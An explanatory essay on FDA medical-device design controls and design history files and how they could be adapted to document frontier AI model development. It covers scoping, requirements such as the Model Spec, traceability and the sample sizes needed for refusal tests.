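# Medical device design history files as a template for documenting AI development

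## What a design history file is and why it has been proposed for AI

A design history file contains the records that show how a company designed a medical device. It covers what the device is for, which requirements the designers set, how they tested the design, who reviewed it and what they changed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required the makers of all but the simplest devices to keep such files since 1997. In 2020, researchers, most of them at Google, proposed a version for AI systems, and policy institutes have since discussed how much of the FDA's approach would suit the most capable AI models.

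The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with Class III the riskiest. Its design rules apply to makers of all Class II and Class III devices and a few Class I devices, including any automated with computer software. Under the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the online text of the rule now in force, a device counts as "adulterated" if its maker fails to comply, even if nobody has found a fault in the device. The people responsible can also face regulatory action.

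### Design controls and their eight stages

The file grows out of design controls, the procedures that a device maker must follow and document while it designs a device. The FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) describes them as "a system of checks and balances" inside the design process, there to bring mistakes to light while they are still cheap to fix. The rules do not tell anyone how to design a pacemaker. They require the maker to have a procedure for each of eight activities, to follow it, and to keep the evidence. Tartal, in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides, lists the eight:

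1. Planning: the maker lays out the stages of the work, who is responsible for each, and how it will manage risk.
2. Input: it writes down the requirements that the device must meet, clearly enough for someone to check them.
3. Output: the designers produce drawings, specifications, code and the device itself, along with criteria for accepting them.
4. Review: at suitable points a team examines the results and records what has to happen next.
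5. Verification: tests confirm that the output meets the written input.
6. Validation: tests on representative units confirm that the device does what its users need in its intended use.
7. Transfer: the maker checks that its factory can really produce the design.
8. Changes: the maker reviews, tests and approves each change before putting it into effect.

People often confuse verification with validation. Tartal explains that verification means "I made the device correctly" and validation means "I made the correct device".

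The same slides follow a single requirement, that a device be "portable", through the seven stages after planning. The firm first writes the weight limit as 3 lb ± 1 kg, notices the mixed units, and corrects it to 3 lb ± 1 lb. The device it builds weighs 3.2 lb, which passes. Then a review turns up users nobody had planned for, lifeguards and the Coast Guard, who will carry the device along with other gear. So the team adds an input requiring the device to fit in a standard emergency bag. For verification, the team gets some of these bags and checks that a device measuring 3 by 2 by 1 inches fits into a packed one. For validation, Coast Guard personnel at several locations carry production units in their bags and report that the extra weight is negligible. The example is trivial, but it shows that the stages loop, which a numbered list doesn't show. A review halfway through sent the team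 back to its requirements, and a good file would hold the old requirement, the new one and the reason for the change.

### From the 1990 Act to the 2026 rule

The FDA's first quality rules for device makers, which took effect in December 1978, had no design controls. Congress authorised the agency to add them in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, after findings that faulty design caused a large share of recalls. According to the FDA's notice of draft guidance on design control (1996), design faults accounted for about 44 percent of the quality problems that led to voluntary recalls over six years. The FDA published the resulting rule on 7 October 1996, and it took effect on 1 June 1997, according to the agency's page on the current rule, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026).

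The design controls were in section 820.30 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 820.30). The last of the section's ten paragraphs created the design history file. As worded in *Design controls* (2011), it required a maker to keep a file for each type of device. The file had to "contain or reference" the records showing that the design followed the approved plan and the rules. Because it could reference records instead of containing them, the file could be an index. The FDA's 1997 guidance allows records to stay in engineers' notebooks, old emails and the quality department's own cabinets, as long as the maker can get at them when it needs them.

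A new rule replaced Section 820.30 on 2 February 2026, leaving the section blank. Device makers must now follow clause 7.3 of ISO 13485, the international quality-management standard for medical devices. The standard's term for the file is "design and development file". The AI proposal uses the older name, "design history file", which is more descriptive.

In *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which announced the new rule, the FDA maintains that it did not fundamentally alter the requirements. That seems right for the file itself, apart from its name. The stages are the same, they apply to the same classes of device, and the maker still has to show records of each stage. Some requirements around the file did change. The old section mentioned risk only in a phrase about validation, whereas ISO 13485 brings risk management into planning, purchasing, production and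 more. The FDA did not, however, make ISO 14971, the separate standard on managing device risks, part of the law. FDA inspectors may now read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule let makers withhold.

The remaining change, by contrast, removes an explicit requirement. The 1996 rule required every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. The new text calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, and the FDA lets the manufacturer choose them. The agency still favors independent review but no longer explicitly requires it. An AI developer who copied the current wording would therefore have no rule requiring an independent reviewer. That seems the wrong requirement to drop when a company is assessing its own work, so the 1996 text is the better model on this point.

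### What the file holds and what other records hold

Device makers keep other records whose old names are easily confused with "design history file." The FDA dropped all of these names in 2026, reasoning that ISO 13485 requires largely the same contents under different headings.

| Name before February 2026 | Nearest equivalent now | What it holds | In the "portable" example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design history file | Design and development file | How the design came about | Why the limit is 3 lb, and why the bag became a requirement |
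| Device master record | Medical device file | How to make the device | Drawings, dimensions and the weight tolerance |
| Device history record | Medical device or batch record | What happened when the factory made a given batch | What the units in one lot weighed |

A factory can make a device from its specification for years without opening the design history, but the manufacturer may need that history when something goes wrong. In its 1997 guidance, the FDA describes a microprocessor-controlled feeding pump that began to behave erratically. Some of the symptoms pointed to the software, but the manufacturer had to admit that it had no copy of the source code. A contractor had written the program, supplied one master memory chip for the manufacturer to duplicate, and left after a contract dispute. The manufacturer therefore had no practical way to repair the software. Partly for that reason,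 the pump was subject to a mandatory recall, and all known units were destroyed. The FDA calls the case extreme but says that many similar ones exist, mostly with innocent causes. People change jobs, contracts end, and designers forget why they made a choice only a few weeks earlier.

ISO 14971 requires a risk management file that links each hazard to its assessment, the measures taken against it and the decision on any remaining risk. Those measures become design requirements in the design history file, and the risk management file refers to the test results there to show that the measures work.

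### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. It is stored as a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which engineers don't choose individually. In the first training run, called pretraining, a program feeds the model large amounts of text and other data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its next predictions. Pretraining takes weeks or months. During that time, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that engineers can restart after a failure or compare the model with earlier versions.

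After pretraining, a model can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant. Developers shape its behaviour through post-training, which uses examples of good answers, judgements about which of the model's own answers are better, and tasks such as programming where software can score the result. Teams often try several training recipes and end up with several candidate models. They run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, both during training and on the candidates. These include attempts to get dangerous help out of the model. The developer then picks a candidate and releases it, usually with added filters and instructions. Work usually continues after release, and an updated version with more post-training or a different mix of data may follow within weeks or months.

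Some of the device maker's records carry over easily to AI. The training code, data and settings together resemble the specification for making a device. The batch record is much less useful, since every copy of a set of weights is identical. The design history matters more than it does for most devices, because a company that has only the weights can copy the model as often as it wants but cannot read off from them why the model behaves as it does. The pump manufacturer was in roughly the same position with its memory chip.

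### The algorithmic design history file

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed an algorithmic design history file modeled on the device file. It is part of SMACTR, a framework for internal audits, in which a company's own staff examine a product before launch. The name stands for the audit's stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors first consider the product's intended use and likely social effects. They then map who built what, partly through interviews, and start a list of ways the system could fail. Next, they collect the product team's documents, including model cards, which describe a model's purpose and performance, and datasheets, which do the same for a dataset. They then try to make the system fail. Finally, they complete the risk analysis and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix what the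 engineers can fix.

The algorithmic design history file would gather the documents from all these steps so that someone could later reconstruct the key decisions, and the audit report would summarize it. The file should point to whatever is needed to show that the company developed the product in line with its ethical values and that the benefits outweigh the risks. Device makers face a stricter test, since they have to show that they followed an approved plan and federal rules, while the AI company would write its own standard. The timing is also looser for AI. Raji and colleagues expect documents to be missing sometimes, in which case the auditors can write them after the fact or have the product team do so. That may be the best an auditor can do with a team that kept no notes, but a record written afterwards is weaker evidence of why people decided as they did.

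The paper illustrates its proposal with two invented products, a photo booth that takes the picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse. The audit of the booth might end with advice to retrain the model on more varied faces, while the audit of the screening tool might lead the company to stall or cancel the project. Each product has a single use, which suits a method taken from medical devices, where the intended use determines how much control a design needs. The paper notes that one algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different risks. A frontier model does both, along with many other tasks. The paper also comes with a worked example for the photo booth, with templates for nearly every document in the scheme. The design history file is one of the few left out, so the proposal gives its purpose and lists its contents but includes no example of one.

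Raji and colleagues had doubts about how well the design history file fits AI development. They call the audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and AI teams rarely like to work that way. Device and aircraft makers still at least partly use a "waterfall" method, in which each phase finishes before the next begins, and this produces documentation almost automatically. AI development is faster and more iterative, so it is harder to audit. AI teams may also never write down their requirements, which makes it difficult to trace what a model does back to what the team intended. And because a model blends its data sources, changing one thing can alter everything else.

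The worry about iteration is probably the least serious of these. The FDA never expected device makers to follow a strict waterfall process. Its 1997 guidance uses the waterfall model to introduce design controls, then says that the model's "usefulness in practice is limited" for complex devices. Makers of such devices overlap design and production work, and parts of a design may enter production before the whole design is approved. The agency's solution is to add more reviews and approvals, which an AI developer could also do.

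The step-by-step process that device designers use to turn a requirement into a product does not carry over to AI training. Designers turn the requirement into a high-level specification, verify it, use it as the input for a more detailed specification, verify that, and continue until they have something to build. Every step is small enough to check. An AI developer that requires its model to refuse help with building a weapon can change the training data or the scoring, train again, and examine the results, but there is no intermediate specification between the written requirement and the finished weights for a reviewer to sign. More diligent record-keeping will not create one, so the file has to rely much more on tests of the finished model and on an honest account of what the developer tried.

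### Later proposals to treat frontier models like devices

Since 2020 the discussion has moved from a company's own files to the role of regulators. *Safe before sale* (2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute discussion paper that draws on interviews with 20 experts, compares Class III devices with foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It concludes that the models are at least as complex as those devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. Its recommendations include an approval gate before a model reaches the market, third-party audits, and compulsory documentation of models and datasets covering both pretraining and fine-tuning (a form of post-training). Developers would also have to document the modifications they plan or can foresee, a requirement close to design control. Most of the sixteen recommendations, though, concern what outsiders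 may inspect, approve or forbid, and offer little guidance on how a developer should run its day-to-day design work.

The paper concedes that the FDA mostly judges whether a device is safe and effective in a narrow setting, and that a foundation model has no such setting. The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research organisation, argues that the FDA's approach translates best to particular applications of AI, where someone can say what the product is for and test whether it works. It adds that listing all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance may be intractable, and that the rules governing systemic risk in finance may be a more useful guide. AI Now still asks, as a minimum, for clear documentation of base models and their training data, because without it nobody can properly evaluate the applications built on them.

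So the case for the file does not depend on the case for FDA-style approval. One can think it hopeless to certify a general-purpose model as safe and still want its developer to write down what it set out to build, what it tested and why it went ahead. The FDA names the manufacturer as the main beneficiary of the device file, and the feeding pump example supports this. Poor design records make a medical device legally adulterated, but an AI developer would face no similar penalty for poor records if the file were purely voluntary.

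Suppose a developer decides to keep a design history file for a new frontier model, Model M. The model is hypothetical, but its schedule is meant to be typical. The developer plans it in January, carries out the first training run from February to April, and has five post-trained candidates in May. It releases one of them in June and retrains it in August. The file opens with a contents page listing the eight stages of design control. For every stage except transfer, the page names the person who keeps the records and says where they are kept. Transfer has only a question mark beside it, because nobody at the company is sure what counts as the factory for an AI model.

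## Deciding which models get a file and when it opens

"Model M" could refer to a family of models, a single release or a chat product, so the developer has to decide what the file covers and when it starts. Anything outside those limits may go unrecorded.

### What counts as one model

Device makers keep one file for each type or family of device. Tartal describes the file as the full history of that type or family, including its changes over time. A company that makes one pump in three sizes can keep a single file, because the sizes share most of their design and the engineers know which parts differ.

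AI developers also sell families of models, often a large, a medium and a small one under the same name. A single file for the family would avoid repeating the records on shared data and code. But the name is a marketing choice, and the models may come from separate training runs. If the small model fails to help with a cyberattack, that is weak evidence that the large one would fail too. People can also easily lose track of which model produced which result in a family file.

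A file for each released version would match what customers use, but it would omit the candidates the developer rejected and the reasons for rejecting them. It would also omit versions kept inside the company, such as a "helpful-only" model, which has few or no safety refusals so that testers can see what it can do.

The checkpoint is the most exact unit for a file, because every test result belongs to one particular set of weights. But a training run produces many checkpoints, and nobody tests most of them. A separate file for each checkpoint would repeat the same requirements without showing why the team moved from one checkpoint to the next. It would also omit the filters, the tools and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins).

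A product is the closest match to a medical device, since a coding assistant has an intended use in a way that a set of weights does not. A product file would cover the tools and the system prompt, which matter a great deal because a model that can run commands on a computer can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window. However, one model may be used in dozens of products, some built by other companies, and its training history would belong in every product's file.

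The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, changes what counts as a "model" depending on the purpose. Its glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows one model to have many versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For assessing risk, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any in wide use. The term means a single version when models are being compared. A design history file could work the same way, with one file for the whole group and a specific version named beside every test result.

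The group still needs a boundary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run. Anything the same company later develops from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. The large pretraining run is a good boundary for a file because it has a date and a budget, which don't change if the product is renamed. The boundary is less clear for a small model trained on a larger one's outputs (distillation) or a model made by merging the weights of several others. Such a model could have its own file that refers to the files of the models it came from.

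Model M therefore gets one file, covering the February–April run and everything the developer makes from it. Its version list has an entry for each set of weights that anyone tests or uses, along with the filters, prompt and tools that go with it. The August version also belongs in this file if the team starts from the existing weights, though it may need new records.

### Why the line between research and development is harder to find in AI

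When the FDA proposed design controls, some companies objected that applying them too early would stifle invention. The FDA (1996) replied that it did not mean to control research, and it excluded concept work and feasibility studies. But once a company decides to develop a design, it needs a plan. It should also document its work clearly enough for an inspector to see where research ended.

Tartal recommends starting when research is ending and the company has shown that the idea is feasible. The company must start before it begins a clinical study or applies to sell the device. Devices in clinical studies had been exempt from the FDA's manufacturing rules, but the FDA decided in 1996 that design controls should apply to them. Some of the design happens during the study, and a company that waited until the end would be too late to benefit from the controls.

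Device makers do not always find the line easily. The FDA's 1997 guidance acknowledges this and accepts that a team may build a quick prototype before writing its requirements. It warns against mistaking the prototype for a finished design, because the prototype lacks safety features and the team has not properly considered how factory-made units would vary. The team therefore has a natural point at which to set the prototype aside and write down what the real device must do. If the team misses that point, the clinical study still sets a deadline.

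AI developers often have no such break. Before a large run, they train many small models to compare data mixtures, model structures and training settings. They then fit a scaling law, a curve that relates performance to factors such as model size, data and computing power, and use it to predict what will work at full size. The winning choices go straight into the large run, so developers have already settled much of its design by the time someone approves it.

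A rough calculation shows how small those trials can be. For a dense language model, one that uses all its weights on every piece of text, the European Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of computing operations used in training, P is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose Model M is dense, with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion training tokens. Its first run needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A trial model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰, a millionth as many. A hundred such trials would add only 0.01 percent to the operations used, yet their results could determine what data Model M is trained on.

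The Commission lets companies leave out experiments that contribute only through "lessons learnt by humans" when they add up a model's training compute. That exclusion is reasonable for measuring compute but would be a bad rule for a design history, which exists largely to preserve those lessons. If the file opened with the large run in February, it would list Model M's settings but not where they came from.

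The better rule is to open the file when the team begins experiments meant to settle how a particular large training run will be done. General research can stay outside the file, with a reference in the file to any earlier result the team relies on. People will sometimes disagree about whether an experiment was "for" Model M, but adding a reference takes so little work that the team can include the doubtful ones.

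### Four possible starting dates

A company that wants a more clear-cut trigger could choose one of four events.

**Committing the compute.** For Model M, this happens in January, when someone signs for the computing time. It is the best of the four triggers because it opens the file before the large run and so covers runs that the company later abandons. If Model M's training fails in March, the designers of the next model will want to know why. The file still leaves out earlier trials unless the team adds them, and this trigger can miss a model that the company builds from existing weights with little compute.

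**Crossing a legal threshold.** The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models, once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. At a steady pace, Model M would pass that threshold about a week into its three-month run. The European Commission therefore wants companies to estimate the total before the large run starts, and they must notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The company should document its assumptions and, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30 percent. The estimate therefore belongs in the file in any case. But if only models that crossed the threshold got a file, smaller models would be left out. Opening the file at the crossing would also miss nearly all the design decisions and any run that stopped earlier.

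**First internal use.** Model M's developer might give its own engineers a candidate in May. This trigger covers models that the company never sells, and the timing is sensible because a model with access to company systems can already cause harm. It misses abandoned runs and the reasons behind the training. The company would also have to define "use", because engineers run tests on a model long before they rely on it for work.

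If a file is opened only at a model's first outside release, its earlier development has to be reconstructed from memory and scattered notes. Models that stay inside the company would never get a file. The AI Act's documentation duties apply to models "placed on the market", which the Commission interprets to include internal use when a model is essential to a service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps the company's researchers write code could arguably fall outside that wording, however capable it was.

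Some developers will adopt the file partway through building a model. The FDA faced the same problem in 1997 with devices already in development. It required companies to identify the stage each design had reached, follow the rules from there without repeating finished stages, and give a detailed justification for any requirement they could not meet. An AI developer could do the same, as long as the file makes clear which parts were added later.

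### Scaling the file to the risk

A full file for every small experimental model would waste a lot of time. The FDA exempted most Class I devices from design controls because it considered its production rules and other general controls sufficient. It kept design controls for some Class I devices, such as surgeons' gloves and protective restraints, where a design flaw could have serious consequences. Some of these devices had already failed in ways that led to injuries or deaths. The FDA also kept design controls for devices automated with software. It reasoned that testing alone cannot assure a sound design when a device contains extensive software, an argument that is at least as strong for AI models.

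The amount of work varies among devices that need a file. The FDA's 1997 guidance suggests more detail, and perhaps more reviews, for tasks that involve new technology than for routine ones.

A general-purpose model has no single intended use to determine its class, so the developer needs another basis. Compute is the obvious candidate because the developer can estimate it before training, though the European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The Commission treats 10²³ operations as a rough sign of a general-purpose model, and the EU line for systemic risk is 10²⁵. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set its line at 10²⁶. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter warned, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, that the 10²⁵ line could cover hundreds of models within a few years, although they had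 written the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind.

A model's capabilities are a better guide to risk, but the developer can only be certain of them after training. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must define risk tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. To qualify, the model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A smaller model related to Model M could have a short file on that basis.

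A developer could use both compute and capability to classify a model. It would set a provisional class from the planned compute and forecast abilities, then raise it if tests showed that the model could do more than forecast. Lowering the class would need a written reason, and planned safeguards should not count as one. The European Commission takes the same view of systemic risk, reasoning that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control.

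### Model M's plan

The developer opens Model M's file in January, puts the model in its highest class, and adds the design plan. The FDA's 1997 guidance lists what a plan would typically cover, including goals, tasks, schedule, responsibilities, reviewers, decision points and document control. The core of Model M's plan fits in a table.

| When | Stage | Responsible | Reviewer | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
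| January | Finish trial runs; fix data and settings | Head of pretraining | Engineer from another team | Trials do not support the forecast for the large run |
| February–April | Large run, with short tests at each quarter of the planned compute | Head of pretraining | Head of risk | A dangerous ability appears before security is ready for it |
| May | Train and test five candidates | Head of post-training | Head of risk; outside testers | No candidate meets the requirements |
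| May | Give staff access | Head of engineering | Head of risk | Tests for internal use are incomplete |
| June | Release one candidate | Head of product | Board's risk committee | Testing is unfinished or nobody has accepted the remaining risk |
| August | Retrain | Head of post-training | Head of risk | The team has not updated this plan |

The plan also names the person in each role. The FDA first proposed that device plans identify the person responsible for each activity, but required only a definition of responsibilities after companies complained that projects were too complex. An AI developer should probably keep the names, since teams reorganise often and a job title may not identify anyone two years later. The head of risk does not run research or products, and the Code of Practice includes the same separation in its model arrangement for large companies.

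The tests at each quarter of the run follow the Code's "trigger points", which can depend on time, compute, stage of development or who has access. The Code treats at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risk evaluations, so if the five candidates are ready in mid-May, a release in the first week of June would be too early.

The May and August rows are still rough in January. The FDA's guidance allows rough estimates at the start of a complex project if the team refines them as it learns more. But it warns about schedule pressure, which has contributed to many design defects that injured people. If Model M's team later cuts testing short to meet the June date, the revised plan has to show who agreed to that and why.

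## Writing requirements and testing the model against them

Once the plan is approved, Model M's developer has to write down what the model must and must not do. Device makers call these statements design inputs. The FDA considers writing them the most important activity in design control, and for a complex device this can take up to thirty percent of the project's time.

### What makes a requirement usable

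According to Tartal, the current rule requires inputs to cover function, performance, usability and safety for the intended use, along with any applicable regulations, standards and risk controls. It also requires them to be complete, unambiguous, consistent with each other, and possible to verify or validate.

Most projects start with what the FDA calls a concept document, often a memo from the marketing staff, which might say that a device "must be portable". That is fine for a concept, but it doesn't tell the engineers how much the device can weigh or what shock, damp and temperatures it must withstand. The FDA expects them to turn it into requirements that someone can check. For example, "must withstand repeated flexing" is too vague a requirement for a catheter. In the FDA's better version, a tester coils the catheter to a diameter of 50 mm and straightens it, fifty times, then looks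 for cracks. Stating a number also lets a reviewer argue about whether it is the right one.

A requirement should normally describe what the device must do and leave the method open. If the concept document calls for a machined aluminium case, the engineers should ask why, since the reason may be electrical shielding or may only be that a competitor has one. They can mark numbers they don't know yet as "to be determined" so that reviewers can see the gap. A requirement that cites a standard may still lack a pass mark. One manufacturer claimed to meet a shock and vibration standard that turned out to contain only a test method.

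The mixed units in Tartal's "portable" example show how much a slip in wording can matter. A kilogram is about 2.2 lb, so 3 lb ± 1 kg allowed anything from 0.8 to 5.2 lb. The corrected limit allows only 2 to 4 lb.

Device makers often keep track of all this in a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. With the tests added, the matrix for the portable device would look like this:

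| Requirement | Output | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs 3 lb ± 1 lb | A 3.2 lb device and the documents for making it | Weigh it on a calibrated scale | Coast Guard staff carry production units and rate the extra weight |
| Fits in the standard emergency bag | A device measuring 3 by 2 by 1 inches | Put it in a packed bag | The same staff report whether they need it in the bag |

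Someone still has to read the rows together. Each row passes when checked separately, but a device of those dimensions that weighed 3.2 lb would be denser than lead. This inconsistency is harmless in a teaching example.

The FDA also recommends building the matrix backwards, by listing each feature of the design and looking for the requirement it meets. A feature with no requirement may be unnecessary or may rest on an assumption that nobody wrote down.

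### Whether published behaviour documents qualify

AI developers already publish documents that resemble design inputs. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to follow instructions, resolve conflicts between them and handle risky requests. It contains hard rules that users cannot override, defaults that they can, and worked examples. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but not how to train models to produce it. This fits the FDA's advice about aluminium cases. The Model Spec usually describes behaviour OpenAI is aiming for between now and three months ahead, so current models do not fully meet it.

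*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) is deliberately closer to a concept document than to a set of design inputs. It contrasts giving a model clear rules with cultivating its judgement, and most of the text explains Anthropic's reasons and the factors it wants Claude to weigh. Shany (2026), in *Evaluating the New Constitution*, describes an 84-page document that also lists "hard constraints", things Claude should never do. Anthropic says specific rules can make a model's actions more "predictable, transparent, and testable", but reserves them for especially high-stakes behaviour because they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. The hard constraints are therefore the part most like design inputs. Anthropic also warns, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, that the document will probably be unclear or even contradictory in places.

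Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) checked the Model Spec for contradictions in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They split the version of 18 August 2026 into 405 rules. Checking every pair would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons, so they put related rules of equal authority into 32 groups and had an AI model search each group five times. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, argue that no reply could satisfy both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 candidate conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

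In one of the five, a user pastes in code that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. One rule requires the model to leave everything else in the text unchanged, and another requires it to produce code that runs, though each is sensible by itself. Another of the five is less convincing because it pairs a rule permitting polite reassurance with one forbidding flattery. A model can satisfy both by not offering reassurance, so this pair doesn't seem to meet the researchers' own definition of a conflict.

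Four or five confirmed conflicts in 405 rules is respectable for a document of this kind, although the search could not have found conflicts between rules in different groups. The FDA's 1996 rule required device makers to have a procedure for dealing with incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting requirements. An AI developer could do the same by recording each conflict, which rule prevails, and who decided.

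The Model Spec does worse on ambiguity. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three AI judges the full text and asked them whether replies by five OpenAI models complied with it. The models were replying to requests that set one value against another. Any two judges agreed about 70 percent of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principle. The requests were hard by design, and both the judges and the Model Spec date from 2025, so these results probably overstate how much judges would disagree about ordinary requests today. But testers can't use a requirement to decide whether a model has passed if competent judges read it differently.

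No behaviour document can be complete in the way a medical device's requirements are meant to be. OpenAI has the more modest goal of listing all the high-level policies that matter for evaluation, and it accepts that real use includes many rare situations that no training process can cover.

### Capability targets and danger thresholds

A capability target states how well the model should do something useful, and is the easiest kind of AI requirement to write. Model M's developer might require the model to fix at least 70 percent of 500 faults taken from the company's own software. Unlike the shock standard, this target has a pass mark, and the developer can check it by running the repaired programs. The developer must keep the 500 faults out of the training data, or the score will partly measure memorization.

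Danger thresholds are harder to write. They describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, so a model that reaches one needs further work but hasn't necessarily failed. The EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes the risk of cyber offence partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". As a design input, that has the same problem as "portable", because it doesn't specify whose barriers, how large a change is significant, or which existing tools to compare against.

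Model M's developer could define the threshold with a test in which people with no security training get one day to break into a practice network. Half of them have the model and half have only a search engine. The model crosses the threshold if the first group succeeds more than twice as often as the second. The factor of two is debatable, but stating it lets reviewers challenge it.

The two kinds of statement can also conflict. A model that is better at finding faults to fix will probably also be better at finding faults to exploit. The developer should write down the conflict in January, when it can still decide which statement matters more.

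### Why the trace stops at the weights

If the portable device is too heavy, its engineers can weigh the parts and change the case or the battery. AI developers can't do the same with a model because, as Raji and colleagues warned, its weights are hard to interpret, let alone relate to requirements.

The team can train Model M to refuse certain requests by writing thousands of example refusals and a scoring rule that penalises harmful answers, but no engineer can then point to the part of the model that produces the refusals. OpenAI notes that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

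The matrix for an AI model therefore needs a different second column, listing what the team did to bring about the behaviour. The FDA counts something as a design output if a planned task produced it and it defines or describes part of the design. The example refusals, the scoring rule, the training code and the weights all meet that definition, as does a filter that blocks dangerous replies. The filter partly avoids the problem because engineers can test and replace it as a separate component. The team should test each safety requirement with and without the filter, since a thief who copied the weights would not copy the filter.

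A matrix also helps find claims with no test behind them. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) built something similar as outsiders, using 56 safety claims from the system cards (published safety reports) for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only 29 of the claims could be tested by sending the model prompts. Of those, 17 matched at least one of the 97 prompts they had selected from an existing safety benchmark. Most of the 27 claims that prompts could not test concerned internal components or evaluations that an outsider cannot repeat. A developer can check such claims by inspection or analysis, which the FDA accepts as forms of verification, so a developer's own matrix should have far fewer blanks.

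OpenAI has published a test set that links clauses to tests in this way. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, each with a short note on what counts as compliance. Overall compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent. The set averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view. OpenAI uses denser tests for particular safety issues.

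The backward matrix is the only device method that fails almost completely, because nobody can list all the features of a set of weights. The nearest substitute is to let testers explore the model without a script and, for each surprising behaviour, ask whether the file should have a requirement about it.

### How many tests requirement R1 needs

The first draft of Model M's main cyber requirement is "Model M must not help with cyberattacks". It has all the faults of "portable". Security staff attack their own systems legitimately, and a textbook explanation helps an attacker a little. The team therefore defines a class of prohibited requests, those seeking working attack code or step-by-step help against systems that the user has no permission to test. It writes a large and varied pool of them based on past misuse. It also defines compliance as a reply that would give a competent attacker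 material help. Requirement R1 then becomes:

*Model M complies with at most 1 percent of requests in the prohibited class, at 95 percent confidence.*

A limit of zero would sound better, but no finite number of tests could demonstrate it. Device plans must state their statistical methods in advance, and for R1 the method is short. Let *p* be the share of requests in the class with which the model would comply. If testers draw *n* requests independently and at random, the chance of seeing no failures is:

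(1 − p)ⁿ

The test should be hard to pass for a model that doesn't meet the requirement. At the limit, *p* is 0.01, and the chance of a clean result should be no more than 5 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07

To show with 95 percent confidence that the model's failure rate is no more than 1 percent, the team needs 299 requests with no failures. The 95 percent means that a model whose true failure rate was above 1 percent would pass this test less than 5 percent of the time.

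A clean sheet is a harsh standard for a good model, though. If Model M's true rate were only 0.1 percent, it would still fail this test about a quarter of the time. The team can allow one failure if it uses more requests. The chance of at most one failure is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473. The model with a true rate of 0.1 percent now passes about 92 percent of the time, up from 74 percent, and the standard for a bad model is just as strict.

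The team has to choose between the two versions beforehand. Suppose it plans for 299, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473, hoping to see no more. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises to about 7.6 percent. The team would record 95 percent confidence when the real figure was about 92.

Testing five candidates causes a similar problem. If all five had a true rate of exactly 1 percent and each took a separate 299-request test, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 22 percent. The simplest remedy is to compare the candidates on one set of requests, pick one, and test it on a fresh set.

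Stricter limits require many more requests. Showing a failure rate of at most 0.1 percent takes 2,995 requests without a failure, and 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. OpenAI's set has roughly three requests per clause of the Model Spec, and passing all three would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

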